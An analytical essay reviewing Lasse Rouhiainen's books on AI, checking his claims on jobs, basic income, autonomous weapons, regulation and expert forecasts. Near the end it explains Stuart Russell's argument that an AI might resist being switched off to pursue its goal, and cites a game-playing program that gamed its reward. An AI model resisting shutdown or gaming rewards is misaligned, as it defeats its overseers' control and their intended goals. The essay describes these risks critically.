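# Lasse Rouhiainen on the ethics, risks and regulation of artificial intelligence

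## Who Rouhiainen is and how his books present the dangers of AI

Lasse Rouhiainen is a Finnish author, speaker and consultant who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to people without technical training. He works from Alicante, Spain, according to *Lasse Rouhiainen*, a profile by the speakers' agency Thinking Heads. His book *Inteligencia artificial: 101 cosas que debes saber hoy sobre nuestro futuro* ("101 things you should know today about our future") came out in November 2018 and introduced many Spanish-speaking readers to the subject. It covers job losses, propaganda, weapons, privacy and the ethics of robots, but much more of it is about what companies and individuals can gain from AI.

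Rouhiainen came to AI from marketing. He writes in *Inteligencia artificial* that he was seventeen when he heard that IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he dates to 1996. Deep Blue won a game that year but lost the match, then won the rematch in 1997. Computer science had never attracted him before. For ten years he lectured on social media and digital marketing, and he watched Google, Facebook and Amazon put AI into their products. In 2016, while researching a book on the future of education, he found many possible uses for AI in teaching but very little written about them. In its first press sheet for *Inteligencia artificial*, Alienta Editorial introduced him as an expert in video marketing, digital marketing, new technologies and AI, and the author of a book of Facebook marketing tips. In a later sheet, Alienta calls him an international consultant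 who has trained hundreds of companies, and mentions that he co-founded ELLIS Alicante, a research foundation.

Talks and training for companies are now a large part of his work. A-Speakers' *Lasse Rouhiainen*, a second agency profile, names Microsoft, Workday and Bayer among his clients and lists four talks, on AI strategy, competitive advantage from ChatGPT, changes industry by industry, and careers. Thinking Heads lists three, including one on technology and society that emphasises ethical and social challenges. Agency profiles are advertisements and are weak evidence of what he says on stage. But his customers are mostly organisations that want to adopt AI, which gives him some reason to describe its dangers as manageable.

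Goodreads dates the English original of Rouhiainen's *Artificial Intelligence* to 29 January 2018. The Spanish edition followed in November with some newer material, including the June 2018 news that an OpenAI program had beaten human teams at the video game Dota 2. The blog post *Book Review* (2024) records that his book on ChatGPT and generative AI (software that produces text and images) was published independently on 1 July 2024. In January 2026, Alienta Editorial published his *Domina la inteligencia artificial antes de que ella te domine a ti* ("Master artificial intelligence before it masters you"), a practical guide with 101 strategies.

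### The format of the 2018 book

Rouhiainen's 2018 book has 101 questions with short answers, in ten chapters. After an introduction to AI, he covers industries, business processes, chatbots, the labour market, driverless cars, robots and the large technology companies, and he ends with two chapters of frequently asked questions. Most of the ethical material is in those last two chapters. Going by the table of contents, the chapter on the technology companies is 48 pages long, and the first chapter of frequently asked questions, which covers fears, ethics and privacy, is 24.

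Rouhiainen tells readers early on that he will not give detailed technical explanations or cover every topic. He says he wants to share ideas and points of view, because he thinks AI needs more public debate and education, and he hopes readers will go on to other sources. He looks mainly at the next three to ten years. That range suits readers planning a career, but it leaves him little reason to dwell on dangers that might take longer to arrive.

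In his seminars, Rouhiainen defines AI as the ability of computers to do things that normally require human intelligence. In the book, he also defines it more fully as the capacity of machines to use algorithms (step-by-step procedures), learn from data, and apply what they have learned to decisions as a person would. This second definition is narrower because it requires learning. It fits an email filter that has learned to recognise spam, but fits Deep Blue badly, since that machine relied mainly on fast search and rules written by its builders.

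Machine learning, in his account, is the part of computing in which machines learn without anyone programming them for the task. Rouhiainen cites Wikipedia for this. He explains the three usual kinds with a pile of 10,000 photographs, some of which show cats:

- In supervised learning, people first give the program labelled pictures of cats, and it then looks for similar ones.
- In unsupervised learning, the program gets no labels and has to sort the pictures into groups by itself.
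- In reinforcement learning, the program gets a reward whenever it answers correctly, much as a dog gets a treat for sitting.

The example works well for a beginner, except that Rouhiainen has the unsupervised program put all the cats in one group, when it could just as easily group the pictures by lighting or background.

Rouhiainen also writes in the same pages, without giving a source, that machines make significantly fewer errors than people who do the same tasks. This remark matters more for the ethics. It is true of some tasks, but a program trained on skewed records can be wrong about the same group of people again and again, a problem known as algorithmic bias. A reader who has just been told that machines err less than people has little reason to look for this bias.

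### Three priorities and eight drawbacks

At the end of his introduction, Rouhiainen names three matters that he thinks deserve more attention and money. The first is retraining the millions of people who will lose their jobs to AI, robots and automation. The second is using AI and robotics ethically, so that they serve human well-being. The third is preventing technology addiction and other disorders that heavy use may cause, such as anxiety and loneliness. He probably gives addiction such prominence because he has lectured on social media for years.

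All three concern what happens to people once AI is in use. Rouhiainen says less at this stage about the companies that build it, though under question 5 he argues that the public should press them to develop the technology responsibly and that almost every country will have to revise its laws. He admits this is hard to do.

The nearest thing to a general map of the dangers comes under question 7, on the advantages and disadvantages of AI. Rouhiainen thinks the hardest challenge is how AI might change us as a species, and his answer is to value the traits that make people human. (He credits Gerd Leonhard, a futurist who writes in this vein, with helping to inspire the book.) He then lists eight further challenges:

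- **Jobs:** AI will change the labour market and could remove a considerable number of jobs, so people will need retraining.
- **Loneliness:** AI will possibly increase loneliness and isolation.
- **Ethics:** products and services based on AI need ethical guidelines.
- **Political propaganda:** campaigns already use AI, and they do so more and more.
- **Geopolitical inequality:** the growth of AI could widen the gaps between countries.
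- **Fear:** the rapid growth of AI is causing unnecessary fear and confusion among the public.
- **Weapons:** AI can become a weapon, a serious problem that calls for quick action.
- **Hype:** many people think that the publicity around AI exaggerates its benefits.

Question 7 has no separate entries for privacy, bias or the loss of human control over AI systems. All three could fall under ethics, but that entry mentions guidelines as a remedy without specifying which harms they should prevent. Rouhiainen does raise privacy elsewhere in the book, for instance in the chapter on chatbots, where he warns that hackers might access people's conversations with a mental health program.

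Rouhiainen oddly includes the public's fear of AI in his list of AI's drawbacks, and he calls that fear unnecessary. This view has some merit. Fear can keep people away from a useful medical tool, and he argues under question 5 that people outside the technology sector often think badly of AI because they do not understand it. He fairly adds that people inside the sector tend to describe it most favorably. But whether a fear is unnecessary depends on what people are afraid of, which he doesn't specify. Some may fear mass job losses or weapons, which are also on his list and which he wants action on.

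Rouhiainen discourages the fear of missing out on AI much less than the fear of AI itself. He opens the second chapter by warning that businesses that ignore the coming changes will suffer great difficulties. His publisher, Alienta, goes further. On the jacket of the 2018 book it promises a place on the winning side, and in its synopsis of the 2026 book it says that those who fail to master AI will fall behind.

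Rouhiainen also words his eight benefits more confidently than his eight drawbacks. He states five of the benefits as plain predictions, including that people will use AI to fight extreme poverty and that it will transform almost every industry. For the drawbacks, he writes that job losses "could" happen, loneliness will "possibly" grow and inequality "could" follow. Caution about forecasts is reasonable, but in 2018 the evidence that AI would reduce extreme poverty was no better than the evidence that it would put people out of work.

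### Jobs, his largest concern

Rouhiainen gives the labour market a chapter of 44 pages, far more than any other danger gets. He starts by citing the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who put 47 percent of American workers at risk from automation within about two decades, and a study by the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated that 400 to 800 million workers worldwide could lose their jobs by 2030. He tends to read such numbers as forecasts of unemployment, which is a stronger claim than the research supports. Frey and Osborne estimated how many people worked in occupations that machines could technically take over, but did not forecast how many would be out of work. Rouhiainen also describes the McKinsey range inconsistently, writing early in the chapter that these people could lose their jobs and later that they would have to change them.

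To predict which jobs will disappear first, Rouhiainen favors a rule of thumb from the investor Kai-Fu Lee that robots will take over any work a person can do with less than five seconds of thought. He expects routine work and data analysis to go early, and work that depends on empathy, creativity or skilled hands to last longer. He thinks it very possible that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, but a few pages later he agrees with a former IBM manager that it will greatly improve the jobs of 1.3 billion workers. Both could happen, to different people, but he does not try to work out who would lose their jobs and who would have better ones.

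His main answer to job losses is retraining. He reports a Finnish government estimate that a million workers, about 40 percent of the country's workforce, will need it, and calculates that the same share in Spain would be roughly seven million people. He praises Finland for paying universities to offer courses of three or four months on AI, robotics and the digital economy. He argues that schools should spend less time on memorisation and more on emotional intelligence, creativity and basic computing. He also suggests that many people who lose their jobs would do better to start a business, using rented AI services and freelancers instead of employees. That may suit some of his readers, but it seems unlikely to work for a 55-year-old warehouse worker with no savings, and he doesn't say what share of those 400 to 800 million people could live this way.

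For people whom retraining doesn't help, he discusses a universal basic income, an unconditional, regular payment of the same amount to every citizen. He gives the idea two full questions, but his own position is modest. He thinks governments should offer some kind of support to people who lose their work, and that a basic income would need a great deal of testing first.

His evidence for basic income is thin in places. He cites a 2009 London project that gave thirteen homeless people 3,000 pounds each, eleven of whom had housing a year later. That is encouraging, but one-off grants to thirteen people can't show what a permanent payment to a whole population would do. He also describes a trial in Ontario as still to come, although the province's new government had announced in July 2018, months before the Spanish edition appeared, that it would end the scheme.

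Rouhiainen reports that paying every American 10,000 dollars a year would mean raising taxes by almost 10 percent. This can't be right as stated, because the payments would total more than three trillion dollars a year, about as much as the federal government then collected in taxes. The figure makes sense only if taxes rise by ten percentage points of national income and the payment also replaces most existing benefits, which is a far more drastic proposal.

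Rouhiainen also handles the politics of a basic income a little loosely. Many of its supporters run technology companies, and he takes their standing as partial confirmation that they are right. But he has just reported the Finnish researcher Roope Mokka's view that such people back a basic income because it protects their own businesses by leaving customers with money to spend. If Mokka is right, their support is weak evidence that a basic income is a good idea.

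### What readers made of it

About two thirds of the 314 ratings on Goodreads give the English edition four or five stars out of five. A recurring complaint among the rest is that Rouhiainen compiles other people's material. A reader called LadyR described the information as second-hand, objected to footnotes that lead to Wikipedia and YouTube, and found some of them misplaced. Another wondered whether reading the experts he kept referring to would have been better. Manuel Domínguez Álvarez, who bought the book because the newspaper *El País* had called its author an expert, was surprised when the opening lines presented him as a lecturer and populariser. He judged the book a guide to what people were saying online on a given date.

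Besides making mistakes about Deep Blue and Ontario, Rouhiainen attributes the voice assistant Siri to Google in his glossary, after correctly attributing it to Apple a few pages earlier. Such errors are typical of books compiled quickly, and they are a reason to check his examples against their sources before relying on them.

Rouhiainen, however, never claimed to be doing original research. He says what the book leaves out and lists the specialists he follows so that readers can consult them. Domínguez Álvarez credited him for that humility and thought the book suitable for complete beginners. Karla Covarrubias, who gave it five stars in 2023, answered the critics more bluntly that of course it is basic, since the title promises answers to common questions.

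Some objections are also mistaken. A reader named Cav complained in 2019 that Rouhiainen proposes a basic income without asking who would pay for it. In the Spanish edition, at least, he devotes a whole question to the idea's problems and treats cost as the biggest.

The book is still recommended to beginners as a first text. In January 2026, Marisela Vital Carrillo summarized it chapter by chapter in *Inteligencia Artificial*, a piece for the bulletin of a preparatory school in Hidalgo, Mexico. She recommended it in connection with a first-semester course on digital tools and raised no objections.

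## Autonomous weapons, ethical guidelines and government posts for AI

Rouhiainen lists weapons among AI's drawbacks near the start of the 2018 book, but he doesn't go beyond that until question 100, which asks whether AI can become a weapon. He answers that unfortunately it can. People have often adapted peaceful tools for war, and he expects armed forces to do the same with AI and robotics. Most of his short answer concerns two open letters against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

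Rouhiainen includes a warning about an arms race but says little about why autonomous weapons would be worse than the ones armies already have. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives reasons that he leaves out. It uses the example of armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a set description, and it excludes cruise missiles and drones whose targets a person chooses. The signatories' main worry is that these weapons need no rare or costly materials, so every major army could mass-produce them. The weapons would then soon reach the black market, where terrorists and warlords could buy them. The signatories also mention the counterargument that machines could spare the lives of the soldiers they replace.

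### The two letters and their signatures

Rouhiainen reports that in August 2017 Elon Musk and 116 chief executives and AI researchers from 26 countries asked the United Nations to ban weapons based on AI. Morris (2017), in *Fortune*, counts Musk among the 116, so Rouhiainen's total is one too high. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes all 116 as founders of robotics and AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), shows 110 signatures, but none of these differences affects the argument.

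The founders' request matters more. Morris points out that they worded the letter more cautiously than the press release, which did call for a ban. The passage Rouhiainen quotes ends with a plea to governments to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers, which they could do without banning anything. Rouhiainen's phrase "weapons based on AI" is also too broad, because it would cover a missile that uses AI to steer towards a target an officer has chosen.

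Rouhiainen attributes the second letter to Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, and reports signatures from 3,105 AI and robotics researchers and 17,701 other people. It is the 2015 letter, but he doesn't date it, so a reader could easily take it for a follow-up. Walsh and the computer scientist Stuart Russell announced it in Buenos Aires that July, when over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 others had signed it, according to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a treaty, gives a later count of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, and the Future of Life Institute has since shown a total of 34,378. Rouhiainen's total of 20,806 falls between these, so he probably copied the numbers correctly when he looked. About 85 percent of the signatories he counts were not AI or robotics researchers, so the total is a better measure of public sympathy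 than of expert opinion.

To address autonomous weapons, Rouhiainen suggests that his readers sign the 2015 letter and get involved with the institute. He also hopes the support of well-known figures will encourage others in the industry to follow.

### An arms race that "should be avoided"

Cav, who complained about the basic income in a Goodreads review, found all this laughable. In the same review, Cav mocked the sentence "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" and complained that Rouhiainen never explains how to avoid one.

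Rouhiainen didn't write that sentence. It is one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which the institute published in 2017 after a conference at Asilomar in California, and the Future of Life Institute has it word for word on its site. In the Spanish edition, Rouhiainen reproduces it under question 86 as the last of thirteen principles on ethics and values. He does say that the institute drew up the principles, but he uses no quotation marks and leaves the name Asilomar to an endnote, so a reader could easily miss that the wording is borrowed. (He also names the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the institute's founder. Bostrom founded a different body, the Future of Humanity Institute, and under question 100 Rouhiainen gives the founder as Max Tegmark, who was indeed one of several.)

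Cav's objection still applies after the correction, because Rouhiainen adopts the principle as his own. He writes that he firmly believes every AI project should follow these guidelines. That makes sense for most of the thirteen. Engineers can build a system that lets investigators find out why it failed, but they can't prevent an arms race. That depends on governments, and Rouhiainen doesn't say what would make governments comply. Walsh was more modest about the whole set of principles, calling them "just a start", as the Future of Life Institute (2017) reported.

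Cav also thinks that generals will never care what AI researchers want, and compares the letters to the scientists of the Manhattan Project who hoped that the United States would not drop the atomic bomb on Japan. Cav describes Robert Oppenheimer as vehemently opposed, but Oppenheimer sat on a panel that told the government in June 1945 that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Other scientists, led by James Franck, did ask for a demonstration first. The government went ahead anyway, which supports Cav's argument as well as the review's version does.

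The signatories of the 2015 letter had already given a fair answer to this kind of doubt. They wrote that chemists and biologists had backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that physicists had backed those against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. The laser ban is the closest parallel, because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had put such lasers into wide use, and under the same UN convention that now deals with autonomous weapons. If researchers can persuade governments, they don't have to persuade the generals, who answer to those governments.

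But blinding lasers were of limited use in war, whereas autonomous weapons could bring faster reactions and fewer dead soldiers, so states would give up much more by banning them. The low cost that the signatories point to also makes enforcement harder. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium or chemical stockpiles, but a drone that chooses its own targets may differ from a permitted one only in its software.

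### What the Geneva talks have achieved

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat (November 2026). On 21 November 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start developing rules. They have two years to propose them, and the rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. One diplomat from a country in favour of new laws called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse. An Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said the effort to set rules had stalled.

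These talks began before either letter was written, but the researchers may have helped to persuade governments. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules. It is hard to say how much of that support is due to the letters, since diplomats, the Red Cross and campaign groups were pushing for the same thing.

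Meanwhile, the arms race seems to have begun. In a joint statement in PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross say a race toward greater autonomy in weapons is "already well underway". Human Rights Watch mentions growing reports that armies are already using autonomous weapons in battle. So Cav was right that the campaign would not stop the most heavily armed states, but too dismissive of it, since about half the world's governments now support it. Rouhiainen had hoped that more of the industry would join in, but governments have turned out to be the main obstacle.

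### Pressure, guidelines and laws

For AI's other dangers, Rouhiainen offers a wider range of remedies, several of them under question 5. The first is public pressure on companies. He doesn't say how people should apply it or what should happen to companies that ignore it. Under question 86, he fully agrees with Gerd Leonhard that companies must regulate themselves, and that if they don't, "we" will have to do it for them. This is the closest he comes to proposing a penalty, though it is unclear whether "we" means voters, customers or parliaments.

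Pressure can change a company's policy, at least for a while. In spring 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a protest against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. This happened months before the Spanish edition appeared, and would have been a much better example for question 100 than another count of signatures. But the commitment on weapons was voluntary, and no law prevented Google from dropping it in February 2025.

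Ethical guidelines, Rouhiainen's second remedy, have the same weakness. He wants developers to follow them and universities to teach them, which could do some good, since many engineers cause harm through carelessness and would behave better if someone had warned them. But under question 82 he writes that some of his greatest fears concern people with evil intentions, who might use AI for war, terrorism or fake news, and he proposes guidelines and new legislation against them. Only the legislation, which he covers in half a sentence, has any prospect of stopping such people.

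His call for new laws is also his vaguest remedy, because he doesn't say which laws countries should revise or what the new ones should require. Later he adds that international legislation will be important for robots, and that anyone interested in AI should treat educating politicians as central. Educating them is sensible, since legislators who don't understand a technology tend to regulate it badly, but this advice doesn't settle which laws they should support.

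Rouhiainen mainly wants the public and private sectors to cooperate on research. He doesn't want the large technology companies to be the only ones developing AI, and calls for open collaboration across borders and between firms of all sizes. This could spread the benefits more widely, but it does little to restrain a company that behaves badly, and a government that shares projects with a company may be slower to punish it. The Partnership on AI, his one example of companies organising themselves, can publish advice but can't fine its members. Some of the big developers set up the consortium to discuss the technology and explain it to the public.

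### The ethics of living with robots

In the chapter on robots, Rouhiainen mostly asks questions. He asks how society can prevent robots from increasing inequality and people from losing their social skills, whether people should trust robots completely, what rights robots should have, and how governments should regulate them. Under question 69 he adds nine more questions, several about education. He says there is no perfect answer and suggests keeping in mind that robots exist to improve human lives.

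Rouhiainen fully endorses one concrete proposal, an "ethical black box" in every robot. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, on which the idea is based, the device would store what a robot sensed and did so that investigators could work out what went wrong after an accident. It is probably the most practical of his remedies, because an inspector can check whether a robot has one. He doesn't say who should require the device or who may read its data. Access is a sensitive issue for household robots, because the recorder might also hold their owners' private conversations, a risk he raises a few pages earlier.

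Rouhiainen offers no view on robot rights, though he is wary of the best-known case, in which Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a human face, in October 2017. He reports that many people saw this as a publicity stunt and that experts thought it could cause problems.

Rouhiainen's practical example in this passage is false. He writes that McDonald's has announced a restaurant in Phoenix, Arizona, run entirely by robots, and predicts that such places will threaten the livelihoods of masses of workers and very probably provoke protests and riots. The announcement was a hoax that spread online in 2015. Automation may well eliminate restaurant jobs, but Rouhiainen advises his readers to look for reliable sources on AI, and he should have checked this story.

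### A minister for technology

Under question 93, Rouhiainen suggests that governments consider appointing a "minister of technology" to handle the main problems of AI and robotics. The minister would keep other leaders informed and deal with privacy, ethical use and the sharing of benefits. Rouhiainen praises two governments for leading the way.

The first is the United Arab Emirates, which made Omar Sultan Al Olama its minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017. In 2020 the government added the digital economy and remote work to the post, which Al Olama still held in 2025. But much of the job is to promote AI. The country has a strategy to become a world leader in the technology by 2031, which gives the minister an obvious reason to be lenient with companies that could help to achieve that goal.

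The second is Denmark, which he says appointed the world's first technology ambassador in February 2017. The newspaper article he cites is from May, when the government named the diplomat Casper Klynge to the post, which it had announced earlier that year. Klynge's job was to represent Denmark to Silicon Valley's technology companies. In 2020 he left to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe, and Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen succeeded him. His move was not improper, but it shows how easily people who deal with these companies for a government can end up working for them.

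The Danish post is a weak precedent for the minister Rouhiainen wants, because an ambassador can talk to Google but has no authority over it. Other governments have since created posts closer to his idea. Spain, where he lives, appointed a secretary of state for digitalisation and AI in 2020, and Canada appointed a minister of AI in 2025. What these officials can do depends on the laws they can enforce and the staff they have, but Rouhiainen discusses neither.

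### How the EU AI Act compares

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than two years after the Spanish edition came out, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its drafters, like Rouhiainen, wanted people to stay in control of AI and to be able to find out why a system failed, but they also specified who must do what, which he had not done.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned some uses of AI in the EU, such as rating people's general behaviour and then treating them badly on that basis, or reading employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, developers have to assess the dangers, check their data for bias, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system also has to keep automatic logs, similar to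 his ethical black box. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

A company that uses a banned system risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations the limit is 15 million euros or 3 percent. National authorities enforce most of these rules, and Spain has set up a separate agency in A Coruña to do so. Rouhiainen's list of remedies includes no comparable means of enforcement.

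The Act also has a large gap, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company in the EU must meet strict rules before it sells software that sorts job applications, but the Act does not apply to a military drone that chooses whom to kill. European governments still depend on the talks in Geneva to address autonomous weapons, the danger on which Rouhiainen demanded quick action in 2018.

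### ELLIS Alicante

ELLIS Alicante, the non-profit research foundation that Rouhiainen co-founded, belongs to a European network of machine learning centres. It describes its field as "humanity-centric" AI, meaning AI that serves people and society, and its researchers study topics such as algorithmic bias and how far people can trust AI systems. Its director is the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, whom Rouhiainen recommended in 2018 as one of the Spanish-speaking experts to follow, when she led data science research at Vodafone.

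The foundation fits his wish for AI research outside the big technology companies better than anything he proposes in the book. Its researchers can, for example, show that a hiring program treats women unfairly and publish the evidence, but a regulator or a court has to make the company change it.

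## Superintelligence, catastrophic risk and the survey of 352 researchers

Rouhiainen says little about superintelligence in the 2018 book beyond defining it. Following Nick Bostrom, he describes it as AI that is significantly more intelligent than people in practically every field. He ranks it above the narrow AI of the time, which handled one kind of task, and general AI, which would match the human mind. He notes that experts disagree about when general AI will arrive, and that some, including Google's Peter Norvig, think it never will. He writes that these debates can cause worry and even panic, and that he won't spend much time on them.

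He returns to the subject in question 90, which asks when AI will do things better than people. Nearly all of his answer comes from one survey.

### The forecasts he reports

Rouhiainen calls the survey the most complete study of AI's progress so far and credits it to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He reports that 352 researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, selling retail goods by 2031, writing bestsellers by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053. They also gave "up to" a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years and automate every job within 120 years.

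These figures match the abstract of the 2017 paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, except that 50 percent was the researchers' combined estimate, not an upper limit. In May and June 2016, the team invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences to complete an online questionnaire, and 21 percent did.

Rouhiainen presents the dates as a probable timetable, which makes them sound firmer than they are. Each is the year by which the researchers gave AI an even chance of success. Some of the tests were also easier than his summary suggests. For translation, AI only had to do about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating.

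He also gives the 45 and 120 years side by side without noticing that they conflict. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they can do every job too. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents about tasks and a smaller group about jobs, and got very different answers to logically almost the same question. Researchers with first degrees from Asia also expected machines to surpass people at everything in 30 years, compared with 74 for those with first degrees from North America. These differences make the survey weak evidence for any particular year, though it is good evidence that experts took the possibility seriously.

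### The outcomes he leaves out

Rouhiainen ends his summary by saying that most of the researchers expected a positive effect on humanity as AI begins to surpass people at basic tasks. But the question was about machines that surpass people at all tasks, a far more radical change.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes. The median answers were 20 percent for an extremely good outcome, 25 percent for a good one, 20 percent for a neutral one, 10 percent for a bad one and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, with human extinction as the example. Rouhiainen is right that the typical researcher was optimistic, but he doesn't mention the finding, in the same short paragraph of the paper, that at least half of the respondents put the chance of something like extinction at 5 percent or more.

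He also omits the finding that 48 percent of the researchers thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, while only 12 percent wanted less. This finding would have fitted well in a book that calls for more public debate.

The 5 percent is a rough guess, and a third of the respondents said they had thought little or very little about when such machines might arrive. But Rouhiainen relies on the same people's predicted dates and optimism, so he can't reasonably ignore their pessimism. His omission may be accidental, since the abstract doesn't mention extinction and he may have worked partly from someone else's summary. Either way, he tells readers that the experts are hopeful without telling them that many also see a real chance of disaster.

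### A "firm conviction" about repetitive work

Rouhiainen accepts that the forecasts may shock people who haven't seen them before, and that it is easy to start imagining AI taking over the world or leaving people with nothing to do. But he is firmly convinced that AI will mainly do repetitive tasks, giving people more time to have fun and to do creative work, which he thinks they are better at.

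He offers no evidence for this, and it contradicts the forecasts he has just listed. Writing a bestseller isn't repetitive, nor is much of surgery, and a machine that outperforms people at every task would also outperform them at creative ones.

The researchers in the survey also expected AI to compose a song good enough for the American Top 40 by about 2027, within ten years of when Rouhiainen was writing. His claim is therefore only slightly easier to defend if he meant the next three to ten years, as in most of the book.

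AI met the first two dates early, because by 2023 chatbots could already translate the major languages well and write school essays that earned good grades. As of late 2026, driverless trucks have carried freight in Texas, but people still drive most trucks. The researchers were much too cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to be routinely proving theorems fit for the top journals in about 2059, but it has already solved some of the most famous open problems in the field. They also expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but robots were still slower in 2025. Rouhiainen's conviction has held up less well than the forecasts, because AI reached some of the most creative intellectual work before it had mastered a dull chore.

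AI Impacts, the research group behind the first survey, repeated it in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. These researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2061 in the first survey.

### Hollywood and the headlines

Rouhiainen discusses the fear of superintelligence most directly under question 82. He attributes most of the fear to a lack of understanding, as he does under question 5, and adds that the media attract bigger audiences with bad news. He writes that one of the most common fears is that people will create a superintelligence that harms or even kills them. He blames this partly on Hollywood, which for years has shown robots destroying their creators, and partly on real AI's ability to see, hear and sometimes walk.

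He then mentions that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk have warned that AI could be dangerous if people don't prepare for it. But he treats their warnings as another source of public fear and never asks whether they are right. He reassures readers that hundreds of experts are already working on the problem, and says he firmly believes they are doing good preventive work. He says that instead of worrying about exaggerated headlines, people should think about how to apply AI, use it ethically and retrain those who lose their jobs.

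A fear can be justified even if it comes from films, which probably shape what people imagine, and ignorance can't explain the answers of 352 machine learning researchers. Rouhiainen's reassurance is also weaker than it sounds, because many of the experts he relies on took up this work because they thought the danger was real. Nearly half the researchers in the survey he cites wanted society to give such work more priority.

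Under question 92, Rouhiainen cites a poll by *Vanity Fair* and the television program *60 Minutes* in which two thirds of respondents thought human intelligence was a bigger threat to humanity than artificial intelligence. The poll is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because someone who thinks people are the greater threat may still be very worried about AI, or about what people will do with it. Rouhiainen also says on the same pages that most of the public doesn't realise how fast AI is advancing, which is a reason not to rely on public opinion about its risks.

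Rouhiainen also cites a British survey by the Royal Society. Only 9 percent of respondents had heard the term "machine learning", though he says most knew it. He says they most feared having AI in their homes and cars, where hackers or governments might listen in, and he finds this fear easy to understand.

### The argument he never sets out

In his answers on fear, ethics and the future of AI, Rouhiainen never explains the main argument that advanced AI could be dangerous even if nobody means any harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known version of this argument in 2014, and Grace and colleagues included an excerpt from it in their survey.

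Russell argues that the goal engineers give an AI system will probably leave out something people care about, because human values are hard to write down completely. A very capable system may then achieve its goal at the expense of what was left out. It will also be more likely to succeed if it stays switched on and has more computers and money, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. This could happen even if the system isn't conscious and doesn't hate people.

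Rouhiainen could have explained the first part to beginners easily, since he already compares reinforcement learning to giving a dog treats. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. That was harmless, but the same kind of mistake could be serious in a system that runs a power grid.

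He comes close to the argument twice. Under question 86 he reproduces thirteen of the Asilomar principles, including one that highly autonomous systems should have goals that match human values, but he doesn't explain why their goals might not match. He also mentions that the full set has a section on long-term problems, but he omits it, including its principle that people should plan against catastrophic and existential risks.

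The other passage is in his answer on weapons, where he reports a warning from the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark says that people could learn to handle fire by making mistakes, but that even small planning errors with advanced AI might cause great problems. He recommends "safety engineering", and Rouhiainen gives as examples a ban on autonomous weapons and a fair distribution of AI's benefits. Both are worthwhile, but neither would keep an advanced system under control.

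Rouhiainen's reading list covers superintelligence better than his own text does. He recommends ten English-speaking experts, including Russell, Tegmark and Bostrom. He credits Russell with many talks on safer AI and says that Bostrom stresses the need to control AI once it becomes advanced. At the end of question 90, he strongly recommends Tegmark's *Vida 3.0*, which discusses superintelligence at length. Readers who follow these suggestions will find the argument for concern, but most beginners probably won't get that far. Rouhiainen gives them little reason to try, because he has already told them that the fear is mostly exaggerated.

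### Was he right to focus on the near term?

Rouhiainen had better reasons for his choice in 2018 than his remarks about Hollywood suggest. In the same survey, 70 percent of the researchers thought Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 percent ranked it among the most important in the field. Sixty-three percent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems. Grace and colleagues also asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast, and half the respondents thought the argument for it was probably wrong. Andrew Ng, another of the experts on Rouhiainen's list, had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

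His readers could also do more about near-term risks. An accountant who learns that software may take over bookkeeping can retrain, but can do little about the goals of a machine that may arrive in 2061. A writer for beginners can't cover everything, and job losses and propaganda were already causing trouble.

But a short section on catastrophic risk would have taken two or three pages, and the book has room for a question on whether AI could bring about world peace. The risk could also have arisen within his chosen period. The researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would surpass people at everything within nine years, which meant by 2025. That didn't happen, but a one in ten chance of so large a change deserved a mention. Readers could also have done something about the risk, since he asks them to sign a letter against autonomous weapons and could have asked them to support safety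 research in the same way.

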